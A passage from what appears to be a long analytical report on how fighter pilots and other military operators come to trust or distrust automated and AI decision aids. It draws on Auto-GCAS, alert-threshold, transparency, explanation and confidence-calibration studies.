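In the table above, the high threshold could trigger the alarm and the low threshold the caution. The pilot would then hear 476 alarms, 17% of them true, and 1,599 cautions, less than 1% of them true. Grading splits the false alarms between two levels without reducing their number. When threats are this rare, even most alarms are false, and a pilot who learns to ignore cautions will miss the 15 threats among them.

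Graded alerts, which separate alarms from cautions, worked better in a 2014 experiment with 60 people, where 88% of the alarms were true. Among participants who could not check the warnings, those with graded alerts acted on 99% of the alarms and 31% of the cautions, while those with a single type of alert acted on about two-thirds of all alerts. The graded system led to fewer wrong decisions and left people more time for their other task.

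When participants could check the raw data, the graded and single-alert systems led to equally few wrong decisions. The graded system still saved time because participants checked nearly all the cautions but only 37% of the alarms, whereas with a single type of alert they checked nearly everything. A pilot with independent evidence might use a graded warning the same way, acting on an alarm at once and checking a caution when there is time.

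Other studies found less benefit from graded alerts. In the simulated chemical production experiment, two alert levels were not significantly better than one. Three levels were better, but 10 of 14 students ignored most of the lowest-level warnings, in effect raising the threshold themselves. In Colcombe's dissertation, graded alerts did not offset the harm from a lower threshold. The cry-wolf effect seems to move to the lower-level alerts, which helps only if upper-level alerts are correct often enough for people to act on them without hesitation.

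Designers can also use a lower threshold for actions that do little harm when they are wrong. DOT&E's 2018 report *Common Infrared Countermeasures (CIRCM)* describes an Army system that starts jamming a possible missile with a laser while CMWS is still checking whether the threat is real. CMWS alerts the crew and releases flares only if it classifies the threat as real, so the crew hears fewer false alarms.

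An AI aid in a fighter could similarly point a sensor at the contact when evidence is weak and interrupt the pilot only when it is stronger. The pilot's defensive turn still requires stronger evidence than a sensor look, because an unnecessary turn has much worse consequences.

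## Under-trust and disuse among fighter pilots

Pilots who get too many false warnings may turn the system off. Doing so is disuse only if the system would still have improved the result; otherwise it is good judgment.

Disuse has at least three possible causes, each of which would leave different evidence. The pilot may have had bad experiences with this aid or a similar one, may not know how good the aid is, or may know it is good but see it as a threat to a professional identity built on personal skill.

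| Cause | Who would refuse the aid most | What would change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Bad experience | Pilots who have seen the most errors | Fewer errors, over enough flights for pilots to notice |
| Lack of knowledge | Pilots who have used the aid least | Accurate information and a chance to try it |
| Threat to identity | Pilots whose own skill the aid replaces, even if they know it is accurate | Giving the aid a different task, more than making it more accurate |

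An experimenter could offer pilots two aids that they know to be equally accurate, one that plans fuel use and one that recommends when to fire. If pilots refused only the firing aid, identity would be a likely reason, provided that errors by either aid were equally serious. Otherwise, pilots might reasonably be more careful about a shot than about fuel. Studies of aids in service are less controlled, but one aid has a long enough record to test all three explanations.

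### How an F-16 decides to take control

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fielding it on F-16s in 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented, overloaded or unconscious.

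Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works:

1. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer projects the aircraft's flight path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the terrain nearby.
4. It compares the flight path with that profile.
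5. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot.

AGCAS triggers based on the time left rather than height. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* reports two cases in which pilots lost consciousness over a Nevada range. The system engaged at about 2,600 feet in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete it.

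The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System gave it three rules, which were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid collision. They put avoiding collision last because earlier systems, which only gave warnings, had annoyed pilots. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep remembers the one in the F-16 as usually late and prone to false "pull up" calls. According to Niedober and colleagues, nuisance warnings led pilots to turn such systems off, and an analysis from 2005–06 found that the rate of ground collisions had not changed although the services had added numerous warning systems. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing a nuisance warning above recovering the aircraft.

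Pilots can also turn Auto-GCAS off. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record. A more cautious version that could prevent every crash would save fewer people if it annoyed pilots so much that they turned it off on more than 2% of the flights when they needed it.

To find out what pilots would consider a nuisance, the engineers had them fly toward terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Across aircraft types, pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

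The engineers called these 1.5 seconds the "nuisance budget". Possible errors in the map, the navigation system and the computer's model of the pull-up are all reasons to start the pull-up early, but the total time allowed for them could not exceed this limit. At 500 knots, an aircraft covers nearly 1,300 feet in 1.5 seconds.

### What pilots said about it

For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who knew the system well. The pilots said they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability in tests, a display that showed when it was about to act, and a pull-up much like the one they had learned to fly.

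These answers support the view that bad experiences with automation cause disuse. The pilots knew what a nuisance was, and their trust grew when the engineers removed it.

Koltai, Ho and colleagues report on the same case study in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, and also found signs that some people lacked knowledge about Auto-GCAS. Some repeated gossip that the system did not work, though none of the crashed aircraft had carried it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system with a similar name.

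Eleven of the test pilots marked on a graph how much they had trusted the system at first and how much they trusted it now. Most had at first trusted it less than they thought its capability deserved, and ended only slightly below that level. This pattern would be expected if they knew little about the system at first and then learned more. But they drew both points from memory, and the graph compared their trust with their own perception of the system's capability, which might have been wrong.

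The interviews took place before the system entered service, with people who had helped to develop it and may have wanted it to succeed. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, therefore interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of the field study. These pilots generally liked the system and trusted it appropriately, but remained somewhat skeptical. When it went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware. A separate online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots linked trust in the system to human factors, what pilots had learned and the situation, so one cause is unlikely to explain all the differences between pilots.

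Pilots who trust a safety system can also take more risks. Three of Koltai's 15 test pilots thought Auto-GCAS would change how people flew, and one admitted to being more comfortable flying lower with it. The display shows two chevrons that move toward each other as the pull-up approaches, and pilots disagreed about whether to leave them on by default. The chevrons let pilots recover before the computer does, but pilots could also use them to judge how low they can fly. Ho and colleagues also found that this cue could change how pilots flew on operations.

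### Publicized saves

The first F-16 that the Air Force credited Auto-GCAS with saving was flying over Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. In September 2016, Aviation Week published a cockpit video of the system rescuing an unconscious pilot. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, calls this rescue the fourth confirmed save.

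Ho and colleagues found that pilots trusted the system partly because it had saved lives. Their interviews cannot separate the effect of a famous rescue from the effect of months of uneventful flying with the system. Publicity is also selective, because popular videos are unlikely to show an unwanted pull-up or a pilot who turned the system off.

The highest public count of saves by the collision avoidance system is 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin still shows this count on *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy*, a page that lists news up to March 2026, but the company may not have updated it recently. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives an earlier count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest save in July 2020. Neither count includes the F-35, which received the system in 2019.

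AI tactical advice is unlikely to earn trust this way. When an unconscious pilot's aircraft pulls out of a dive, everyone who sees the video knows it would otherwise have crashed. If a pilot turns because an AI advised it and no missile hits, nobody may ever know whether the turn was necessary.

### Whether pilots resist what displaces their skill

Many people in and around air forces attribute disuse to culture. They argue that fighter pilots compete for their jobs and earn their standing through skill, so they will find reasons to reject a machine that makes them less special by performing the same task.

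Koltai and colleagues describe a mindset of supreme confidence that fighter pilots need for their dangerous work. Some people in the Air Force believed that crashing into the ground "weeds out the weak", so good pilots would not need the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). Nearly every pilot mentioned a colleague who had died in such a crash, yet several described the system as useful for other pilots without saying it would make them safer too. Older pilots at test pilot meetings stressed that automation could not replace the pilot.

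When the researchers asked the test pilots how much automation they would accept, 64% chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and tells the pilot afterwards. The pilots with the least experience of Auto-GCAS chose the lowest levels. This pattern suggests that a lack of knowledge explains pilots' reluctance better than a threat to identity, which should not fade just because a pilot has used the system more.

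Pilots studied by Ho and colleagues said that an activation did not hurt reputation, apparently meaning the reputation of the pilot it rescued. This finding also counts against the cultural argument, because pilots would have a reason to turn the system off if needing it were shameful.

None of these studies compared pilots with the general public, so they cannot show whether pilots are more or less willing than other people to trust technology. The closest comparison is with the engineers who worked on Auto-GCAS. Niedober and colleagues report that 80% of 15 engineers chose the same high level of automation. That differs from the pilots' result by two or three people, and both groups knew the system unusually well. The French fighter crews may have preferred a human controller to an equally reliable AI because they were defending their profession, or because they had worked with human controllers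 before.

History also gives reason to doubt that pilots generally resist automation. Steven Fino's book *Tiger Check* (2017) traces the automation of US fighter pilots' work back to 1950. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute lists automated gunsights, digital flight controls and a precision-landing mode among the changes aviators have adapted to, and describes their determination to win in combat as unchanged. Pilots who want to win have a strong reason to use automation that helps them do so, even if it takes over part of their work.

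Auto-GCAS has an important weakness as a test of the cultural argument. It acts only after the pilot should already have pulled up, so it never overrides a pilot who is flying well. Pilots who accepted a computer that briefly takes the controls might still resent one that tells them when to fire, because that decision is more central to their profession.

Culture may have limited the use of Auto-GCAS more through the Air Force's budget than through pilots' choices, since pilots could not use the system until the Air Force bought it. Work began in 1984, and the system took 30 years to reach operational squadrons. For the first 13 years, the program treated it mainly as a tool to support other tests. US money for further development had run out by 1996, and the team found a partner in Sweden. Koltai and colleagues heard that combat systems often got funding ahead of safety systems, so supporters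 began to present Auto-GCAS as an improvement in combat as well. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to halve their accidents, which made the system much easier to justify. Technical problems also took time to solve, so disuse does not explain the whole delay.

### The Air Force and trust in AI in 2026

The Department of the Air Force adopted an AI strategy in April 2026. One of its aims is to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. In May the service was finalizing a course to teach all its personnel the basics of AI but had not announced a start date, according to Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force launches AI training program for all airmen* (2026).

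General instruction may correct some false beliefs, but a pilot cannot learn from it how often a particular aid misidentifies a contact under jamming. The West Point cadets' background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

Politicians and former officials disagreed about whether trusting AI too much or too little was the greater danger. In May, Vice President JD Vance told graduating Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). In July, Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, argued that once an AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the service should "let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*).

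These positions are closer than they sound, because Kendall's applies only once someone has established that the AI decides better. At the same event, Kendall said that operators would have to build trust in uncrewed wingmen over time, through simulations and exercises (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) summarizes a related warning from Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, that pilots might not fully trust the drones unless the Air Force involved operators early in their development. The Auto-GCAS record supports both of them, since its test pilots helped set the 1.5-second limit and came to trust the system as they used it.

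By September the discussion had moved to AI agents. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with these agents. At an Air Force conference the same month, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons, stressed that airmen must trust their systems when they have only seconds to stop a drone attack. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, quotes him on the need to work at building that trust. Hiatt has a commercial interest in that trust. Having only seconds to act is a reason to test a weapon thoroughly beforehand, but it doesn't show that the weapon deserves trust.

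### When refusal is correct

Much of this debate treats airmen's distrust as an obstacle. But a pilot who distrusts an aid that nobody has tested in realistic conditions is well calibrated.A simple calculation shows how much evidence a pilot may need before relying on such an aid. If an aid succeeds in n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

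1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In *USAF Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts*, Bailey (2026) counts 27 intercepts by the AI-controlled X-62A. Even if every one succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 10.5%, so a pilot who fails in 5% of similar intercepts could not conclude that the AI was better. It would take about 300 flawless trials to show that the failure rate was below 1%. That result would apply only to the conditions tested, so new trials would be needed for an opponent who jams the radar.

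Pilots can refuse an unproven aid in combat while using it as much as possible in simulators and exercises. If they refused it everywhere, they would never learn that it had become good.

Whether pilots should rely on an aid can also change as the aid improves. The first version of Auto-GCAS, in 1984, worked in only some flight conditions and used a radar altimeter to detect terrain. A radar altimeter measures height above the ground below the aircraft, so it cannot detect a mountain ahead. A pilot would have been right not to rely on that version, but turning off today's version without a specific reason is probably a mistake.

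## Explaining a recommendation in seconds

Even a pilot with good reason to use an aid must decide whether to follow each recommendation. An explanation can help if the pilot has time to read it and it points to something the pilot can check.

Many experiments on this question use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as how well an interface helps a person understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. (An agent here is software that plans or acts with some independence.) They divide the information into three levels:

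- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely success is and how uncertain the forecast is.

Chen and colleagues adapted these levels from an older theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives things, understands what they mean and then predicts what will happen. Each level in that theory builds on the one before, but an interface can skip a level. Chen and colleagues suggest that levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short.

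### One threat call at three levels

*Transparency of Military Threat Evaluation through Visualizing Uncertainty and System Rationale* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) describes threat evaluation as judging a target's intent, capability and opportunity. In the invented example below, a contact is 30 nautical miles away, the gap is closing at 1,000 knots, and the aid uses an assumed range of 25 miles for the contact's missile.

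| Level | What the pilot would read | Reading time at four words a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contact 14 hostile, top threat. Turn left now. | 2 seconds |
| 2 | Nose on you 20 seconds. Radar matches enemy fighter. No IFF reply. Controller's call not used. | 4 seconds |
| 3 | Hold course: inside its missile range in 18 seconds. Turn now: stay outside. Missile type assumed. | 4 seconds |

Reading everything takes 10 of the 18 seconds before the contact's missile can reach the pilot. Reading only levels 1 and 3 takes 6 seconds.

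Skipping level 2 saves time but removes the best chance of catching a mistake. Level 2 shows the pilot that the aid has not used the controller's call, so that call is independent evidence. Level 3 cannot replace it, because the forecast is valid only if the contact is hostile. If the contact is a friend, the countdown makes acting on the mistake seem urgent. Levels 1 and 3 may be enough for a defensive turn, which usually does limited harm if the contact is a friend, but the pilot needs the evidence in level 2 before firing.

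### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct several uncrewed vehicles with an agent's help. For each mission, the agent recommended one plan and offered one alternative. Its recommendation was wrong in three of eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

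Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans. The second added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainties, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed in an unknown way.

Adella Bhaskara of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group gives the results in a 2017 review of this research, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key*. The first row below comes from subtracting the improvements reported in the review. The last column combines the two rates for five right recommendations and three wrong ones.

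| Display | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | All decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | about 76% | about 55% | about 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about 86% |

People who saw only the plans did little better than if they had always accepted the agent's first choice, which was right 62.5% of the time. Reasons helped them both accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Information about uncertainty mostly helped them reject wrong advice. Response time and workload did not increase, although Chen and colleagues had expected more information to mean more work.

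Three features of the experiment made errors easier to catch than they would be in a cockpit. Participants received messages containing the facts that made the agent's plan wrong, while a pilot may have only the evidence the aid has already used. The explanations were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, whereas a faulty sensor in a fighter could corrupt both. The agent's frequent errors also constantly reminded participants to check it.

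Rejecting bad advice was also simpler, because the only alternative was the second plan. Chen and colleagues point out that a person can reject wrong advice and still choose a wrong action. A pilot who rightly rejects "turn left" must still choose a better maneuver.

Another experiment suggests that adding one detail to a reason can undo much of its benefit. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people guided a convoy through a simulated city while watching for hostile targets and answering messages from headquarters. An agent recommended 18 route changes, 6 of them wrong. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third saw the reason and how many hours old the report behind it was.

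| What the group saw | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | People who accepted at least one, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 18 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 11 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 14 |

In what appears to be an earlier publication of the same experiment, Bhaskara found no difference between the groups in how often they rejected right recommendations, so the people who saw only a reason were not simply rejecting more recommendations of every kind. A reason such as "dense fog" probably helped because it showed people which of headquarters' messages about activity along the route to compare it with.

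Wright and colleagues think the report's age created ambiguity. A participant who learned that a fog report was four hours old still did not know whether the fog had cleared. Time pressure does not explain the result, because the simulation paused while participants decided. In a cockpit, "last friendly reply 40 seconds ago" could create the same ambiguity unless the pilot has learned how much weight to give a reply of that age.

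In a second experiment, participants could also see hazards on the alternative route, and the agent's reasons made little difference. Reasons seem to help most when people lack the information to judge a recommendation for themselves.

Bhaskara reviewed five studies, and Chen was an author of at least four of them, so the evidence for the model up to 2017 came largely from its developers. Showing reasons generally improved performance, but adding further information sometimes made it worse. In a study by Selkowitz and colleagues, people understood a robot's situation best when the display included predictions, but that advantage disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. In a route-planning study, people who saw both predictions and reasons used more fuel than people who saw reasons alone. Nobody had yet tested whether levels 1 and 3 were enough under time pressure, or whether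 a heavier workload would cancel the benefits of transparency.

### When the pilot is already busy

A newer experiment suggests that workload matters a great deal. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a report from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. Each had to keep a moving circle on a target, respond to warning lights, change radio settings and manage fuel at the same time. Automation could take over a task when a computer model estimated that the workload was too high.

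The experimenters compared a display that explained the automation's state and reasons with one that gave little explanation. They also varied whether the automation took over the task by itself or suggested a handoff and let the aviator decide.

Vogl and colleagues had predicted that the explanations would reduce workload and improve both awareness and trust. Instead, workload rose, and the aviators generally understood the situation less well and were worse at predicting what would happen next. Trust did not change significantly. The finding on awareness is less certain than the one on workload, because in one of the report's analyses the aviators predicted better with the explanatory display.

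Letting the aviators decide about handoffs improved their understanding and made their reliance on the automation more appropriate. But their workload was highest when they had both this decision and the explanatory display. A pilot who receives tactical advice likewise has an explanation to read and a decision to make. Vogl and colleagues recommend leaving explanations off the display during demanding phases and providing them on request, or in training and rehearsal.

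Mercado's participants may have avoided this extra workload because choosing a plan was their main task and the explanation was about that choice. The Army aviators had to look away from four continuing tasks to read about the automation. Their explanations covered why a task should be handed to the automation, and the experiment did not measure whether they helped anyone catch wrong tactical advice, so it is better evidence of the workload explanations add than of their benefits.

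Checking even one sentence can take a long time. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), 40 military aircrew flew a low-level route in virtual reality at France's air and space force academy. Every 90 seconds, a simulated drone proposed a target with a picture and a sentence describing the target's position relative to a reference point. The crew member had ten seconds to judge whether the sentence was correct.

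Before training on this task, the two groups took 7.5 and 7.9 seconds on average and got about half of the answers wrong. Half of the sentences were false, so they could have done as well by guessing. A check of that length would use about 14% of the 54 seconds that a pilot who commits late has before reaching firing range, and the aircraft would get about two miles closer. Working out directions from a tilted picture is probably harder than comparing an IFF reply with a label, but the result shows that a short explanation is not necessarily quick to check.

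### Explanations before a mission and in debrief

An explanation given during a decision has to be about the specific contact the pilot is dealing with. Before a mission, pilots can study how an agent usually behaves and where it fails. In debrief, they can spend an hour on a single recommendation, replaying the sensor data and asking what would have changed the recommendation.

Many air-combat agents are hard to explain because developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions in simulation and receives a numerical reward for good results. The agent stores what it learns in the settings of a neural network, which contains no written rule such as "turn when the enemy is within 25 miles".

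*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) tries to explain such an agent with a grid that compares the actions it chose with the alternatives. Each cell gives the average reward over 1,000 simulated episodes. Slowing down, for example, earned less than some other actions.

Engineers and pilots can use this kind of explanation before a mission to learn which actions the agent tends to favor, but an average over 1,000 episodes does not explain why the agent recommends a turn against a particular contact. The developers also chose the reward, so an agent that scores well by their measure may still use tactics that would not work against a real enemy.

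"What if" explanations can address single decisions by showing whether the agent would act differently if part of the situation changed. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Decisions that Explain Themselves* to generate explanations in ordinary language, which they tested with 14 people. Developers found 20.9% more abnormal behaviors and limitations than with an earlier method. The test used a driving task and a video game, but a squadron could ask similar questions about a combat agent. For example, pilots should know before they fly whether one friendly IFF reply would change a "hostile" label.

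Researchers are also working on explanations for use during the task. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) is about recommendations for keeping aircraft out of a no-fly zone. Linköping University's *Self-Explanatory Automation for Fighter Aircraft* describes a project that will simulate critical situations to find design principles for fighters.

*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a German Aerospace Center display that gives a quick summary of a plan, with details on request. The researchers worked with fighter pilots to design it for directing several drones. The display always shows the plan's expected success, how well it meets the mission's objectives, and its risk. Below these, icons turn yellow or red when something such as timing or the danger to the drones needs attention,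 and the pilot can select an icon to see why. If a new missile site threatens the current plan, the display shows that plan beside two alternatives.

The layout follows the Army laboratory's advice to provide details only on request. Airline and drone pilots did well with earlier displays of this type, but fighter pilots had not yet evaluated this one.

The summary could also mislead pilots. In the published example, a plan that meets 60% of the objectives at 80% risk has an expected success of 40%. That fits an average of 60% for objectives and 20% for safety (100% minus the risk). If this is the formula, a plan that achieves nothing at no risk would score 50%. Pilots would need to know that the figure is a score for comparing plans, not the probability that the mission will succeed.

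### Whether explanations calibrate trust

Chen and colleagues expect transparency to calibrate trust, which can mean lowering it, so Mercado's trust ratings are weak evidence of calibration. Participants trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the simplest, although the agent was wrong equally often with all three. They also accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, which is better evidence.

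Higher trust ratings did not accompany better decisions in the convoy experiment either. Bhaskara reports only small differences in trust between the groups, but the group that saw a reason without the report's age gave the lowest average rating and accepted the fewest wrong recommendations. A direct test of calibration would vary the agent's reliability and measure whether people's reliance follows it more closely when they see explanations.

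An explanation may not do much for trust once people have seen the agent fail. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes an experiment in which people watched a robot make a mistake. The experiment tested whether insight into the robot's reasoning would affect how reliable people thought it was. As the title indicates, the robot's reliability may matter more. This may be reasonable, since a clear account of a mistake doesn't make the next one less likely.

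### Persuasion or easier checking

Critics worry that giving a reason makes even a wrong recommendation more convincing. Israeli personnel who approved AI-recommended strikes more readily after seeing source data may be an example. In the convoy experiment, people who also saw the report's age accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations as those who saw only a reason. They still accepted fewer than people who saw no reason, so the experiment is stronger evidence against explaining too much than against explaining at all.

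Whether persuasion does harm depends on how accurate the aid is. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right advice from 80% to 90% and of wrong advice from 40% to 55%. As in the earlier example, rejecting right advice loses 10 units and following wrong advice loses 100.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Aid right 95% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Extra right advice accepted | 95 | 90 |
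| Extra wrong advice accepted | 7.5 | 15 |
| Net effect of the explanation | 200 units saved | 600 units lost |

With these figures, the explanation helps only if the aid is wrong less than about 6% of the time. The same explanation could therefore be useful in clear conditions and harmful under jamming.

An explanation can also make checking faster, which is the best reply to the critics. In the earlier example, checking the aid's advice was worthwhile if the delay caused a loss of less than about 1.1 units. If each second of delay causes a loss of 0.3 units, an eight-second search through the displays causes a loss of 2.4 units and is not worthwhile. An explanation that directs the pilot to the right evidence might cut the check to two seconds, including reading time, which would reduce the loss to 0.6 units and make the check worthwhile.

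The short reason in the convoy experiment probably worked because it named a condition that people could compare with a message from headquarters. Similarly, a pilot who reads "No IFF reply, controller's call not used" would know to ask the controller, whereas "Behavior consistent with an attack" would give the pilot no such condition to check, however convincing it sounded.

If an enemy deceives an aid's sensors, the aid can give an accurate explanation for a wrong recommendation. For example, it may mistake a decoy that imitates a fighter's radar for the fighter itself, and accurately give "radar matches enemy fighter" as its reason. Researchers testing cockpit explanations should therefore include wrong recommendations with plausible reasons, and count how often pilots accept them.

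## Showing confidence and alternative identifications

A pilot can read a confidence score such as "82%" faster than even a short explanation, but the number helps only if the aid's scores are accurate. A display can also list what else the contact might be, which takes longer to read but may keep the pilot from settling on one answer too early.

### When an 80% score deserves belief

A classifier is software that assigns a contact to one of several categories, usually with a confidence score. It is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the calls it scores at 80% should be correct.

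Engineers measure this by grouping past identifications with similar confidence scores and comparing each group's score with the share of its identifications that were correct. This hypothetical test covers 1,000 identifications.

| Score shown | Calls | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points |

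The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of calls in each group:

(0.2 × 0) + (0.3 × 10) + (0.5 × 5) = 5.5 percentage points

Both gaps come from overconfidence. A pilot who needs a 90% chance that a contact is hostile before firing would see 95% and wrongly think there was a margin to spare.

A confidence score with a low overall calibration error can still be wrong in particular conditions. If the aid in the earlier jamming example showed its 80% average accuracy for every contact, its calibration error would be zero, but the score would be too low in clear conditions and too high under jamming. Engineers therefore need to test calibration separately for each condition and for "hostile" and "friendly" calls.

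Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose engineers calibrate an aid in exercises where half the contacts are hostile. A score of 80% then means that a hostile contact is four times as likely as a harmless one to produce the sensor evidence. On a patrol where 1 contact in 10 is hostile, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 9 that the contact is hostile, or a probability of about 31%. The software can correct for this only if someone gives it the new base rate, which nobody may know in the first hours of a war.

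### Contacts missing from the training data

Many classifiers have no output for "none of these". Their final step is often softmax, which converts the model's raw scores for the types it knows into percentages that add to 100. Only the differences between the raw scores affect the result. A contact that closely resembles a known enemy fighter might get raw scores of 9, 6 and 6 for three known types. A new drone that resembles none of them might get 1, −2 and −2. In both cases the display would show 91% for the first type.

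Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, note that current target classifiers perform poorly in complex environments that their training data did not capture. Jamming can create such an environment even around a familiar aircraft, because it changes the signals the classifier receives. Decoys are harder still to deal with because they are designed to produce the signals that the classifier associates with a real fighter, so a successful decoy may get a very high confidence score.

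One remedy is for the software to estimate how much a contact differs from the training data, and to withhold the label or warn the pilot when the difference is too large. This should work better against a new type of aircraft than against a decoy made to look familiar. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) proposes a method that allows for identities outside the software's list. In belief models of this kind, the software can also assign part of its belief to "hostile or friendly" without dividing it between the two. The pilot could then distinguish a contact with strong but conflicting evidence from one with hardly any evidence, although a simple percentage might be 50% for both.

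### How one label becomes the starting point

Anchoring means adjusting too little from the first answer given. A pilot who sees "hostile" before examining a contact may look for reasons to reject that label instead of asking what the contact is. Ambiguous evidence, such as a missing IFF reply, then seems to fit the label.

Suppose the aid correctly estimates an 82% chance that a contact is hostile, and the contact then sends an encrypted friendly reply. If, as in the Black Hawk example, a friend is 20 times as likely as an enemy to send that reply, the chance that the contact is hostile should fall to about 19%. A pilot who anchors on the aid's estimate and makes only half of that adjustment ends up at about 50%.

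With a bare label, the pilot also has to guess how certain the identification is. A pilot who takes "hostile" to mean 99% certain would still be 83% certain after a full adjustment, as in the Black Hawk example.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that found more anchoring when people saw an AI's recommendation before making their own decision. Another study it cites found no significant difference in accuracy between people who saw the recommendation before deciding and those who saw it after.

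A flight simulator experiment suggests that the wording of advice matters too. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* describes 27 pilots who each flew 20 approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display describing the icing, and nine had a command display telling them what to do. Both displays helped when their information was correct, but when it was wrong, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially with the command display. Anchoring could explain this, but the pilots may also have obeyed the commands without considering the evidence.

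A briefing can also set a starting point. In an experiment reported in *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided which soldiers were enemies. They mistook friendly or neutral figures for enemies slightly more often when their instructions had warned of a general threat. The difference was marginal, but an AI label on a specific contact could have a larger effect.

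### Confidence displays for pilots and soldiers

The best-known test of a changing confidence display also used an icing aid. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had two groups of 15 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other had a display of the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time, which Taylor describes as a trend display.

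Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, so a pilot who sticks with the wrong one may make the stall worse.

The reversals are encouraging evidence against anchoring, because these pilots changed their response after a poor first decision. But they could feel or see that the aircraft was not recovering, and a fighter pilot who fires at a misidentified contact gets no such signal in time. The display would therefore have to change the decision before the shot, and the experiment's published summary does not separate better first decisions from better corrections afterward.

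For identification, an aid for infantry is a closer comparison. As with IFF, a device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies.

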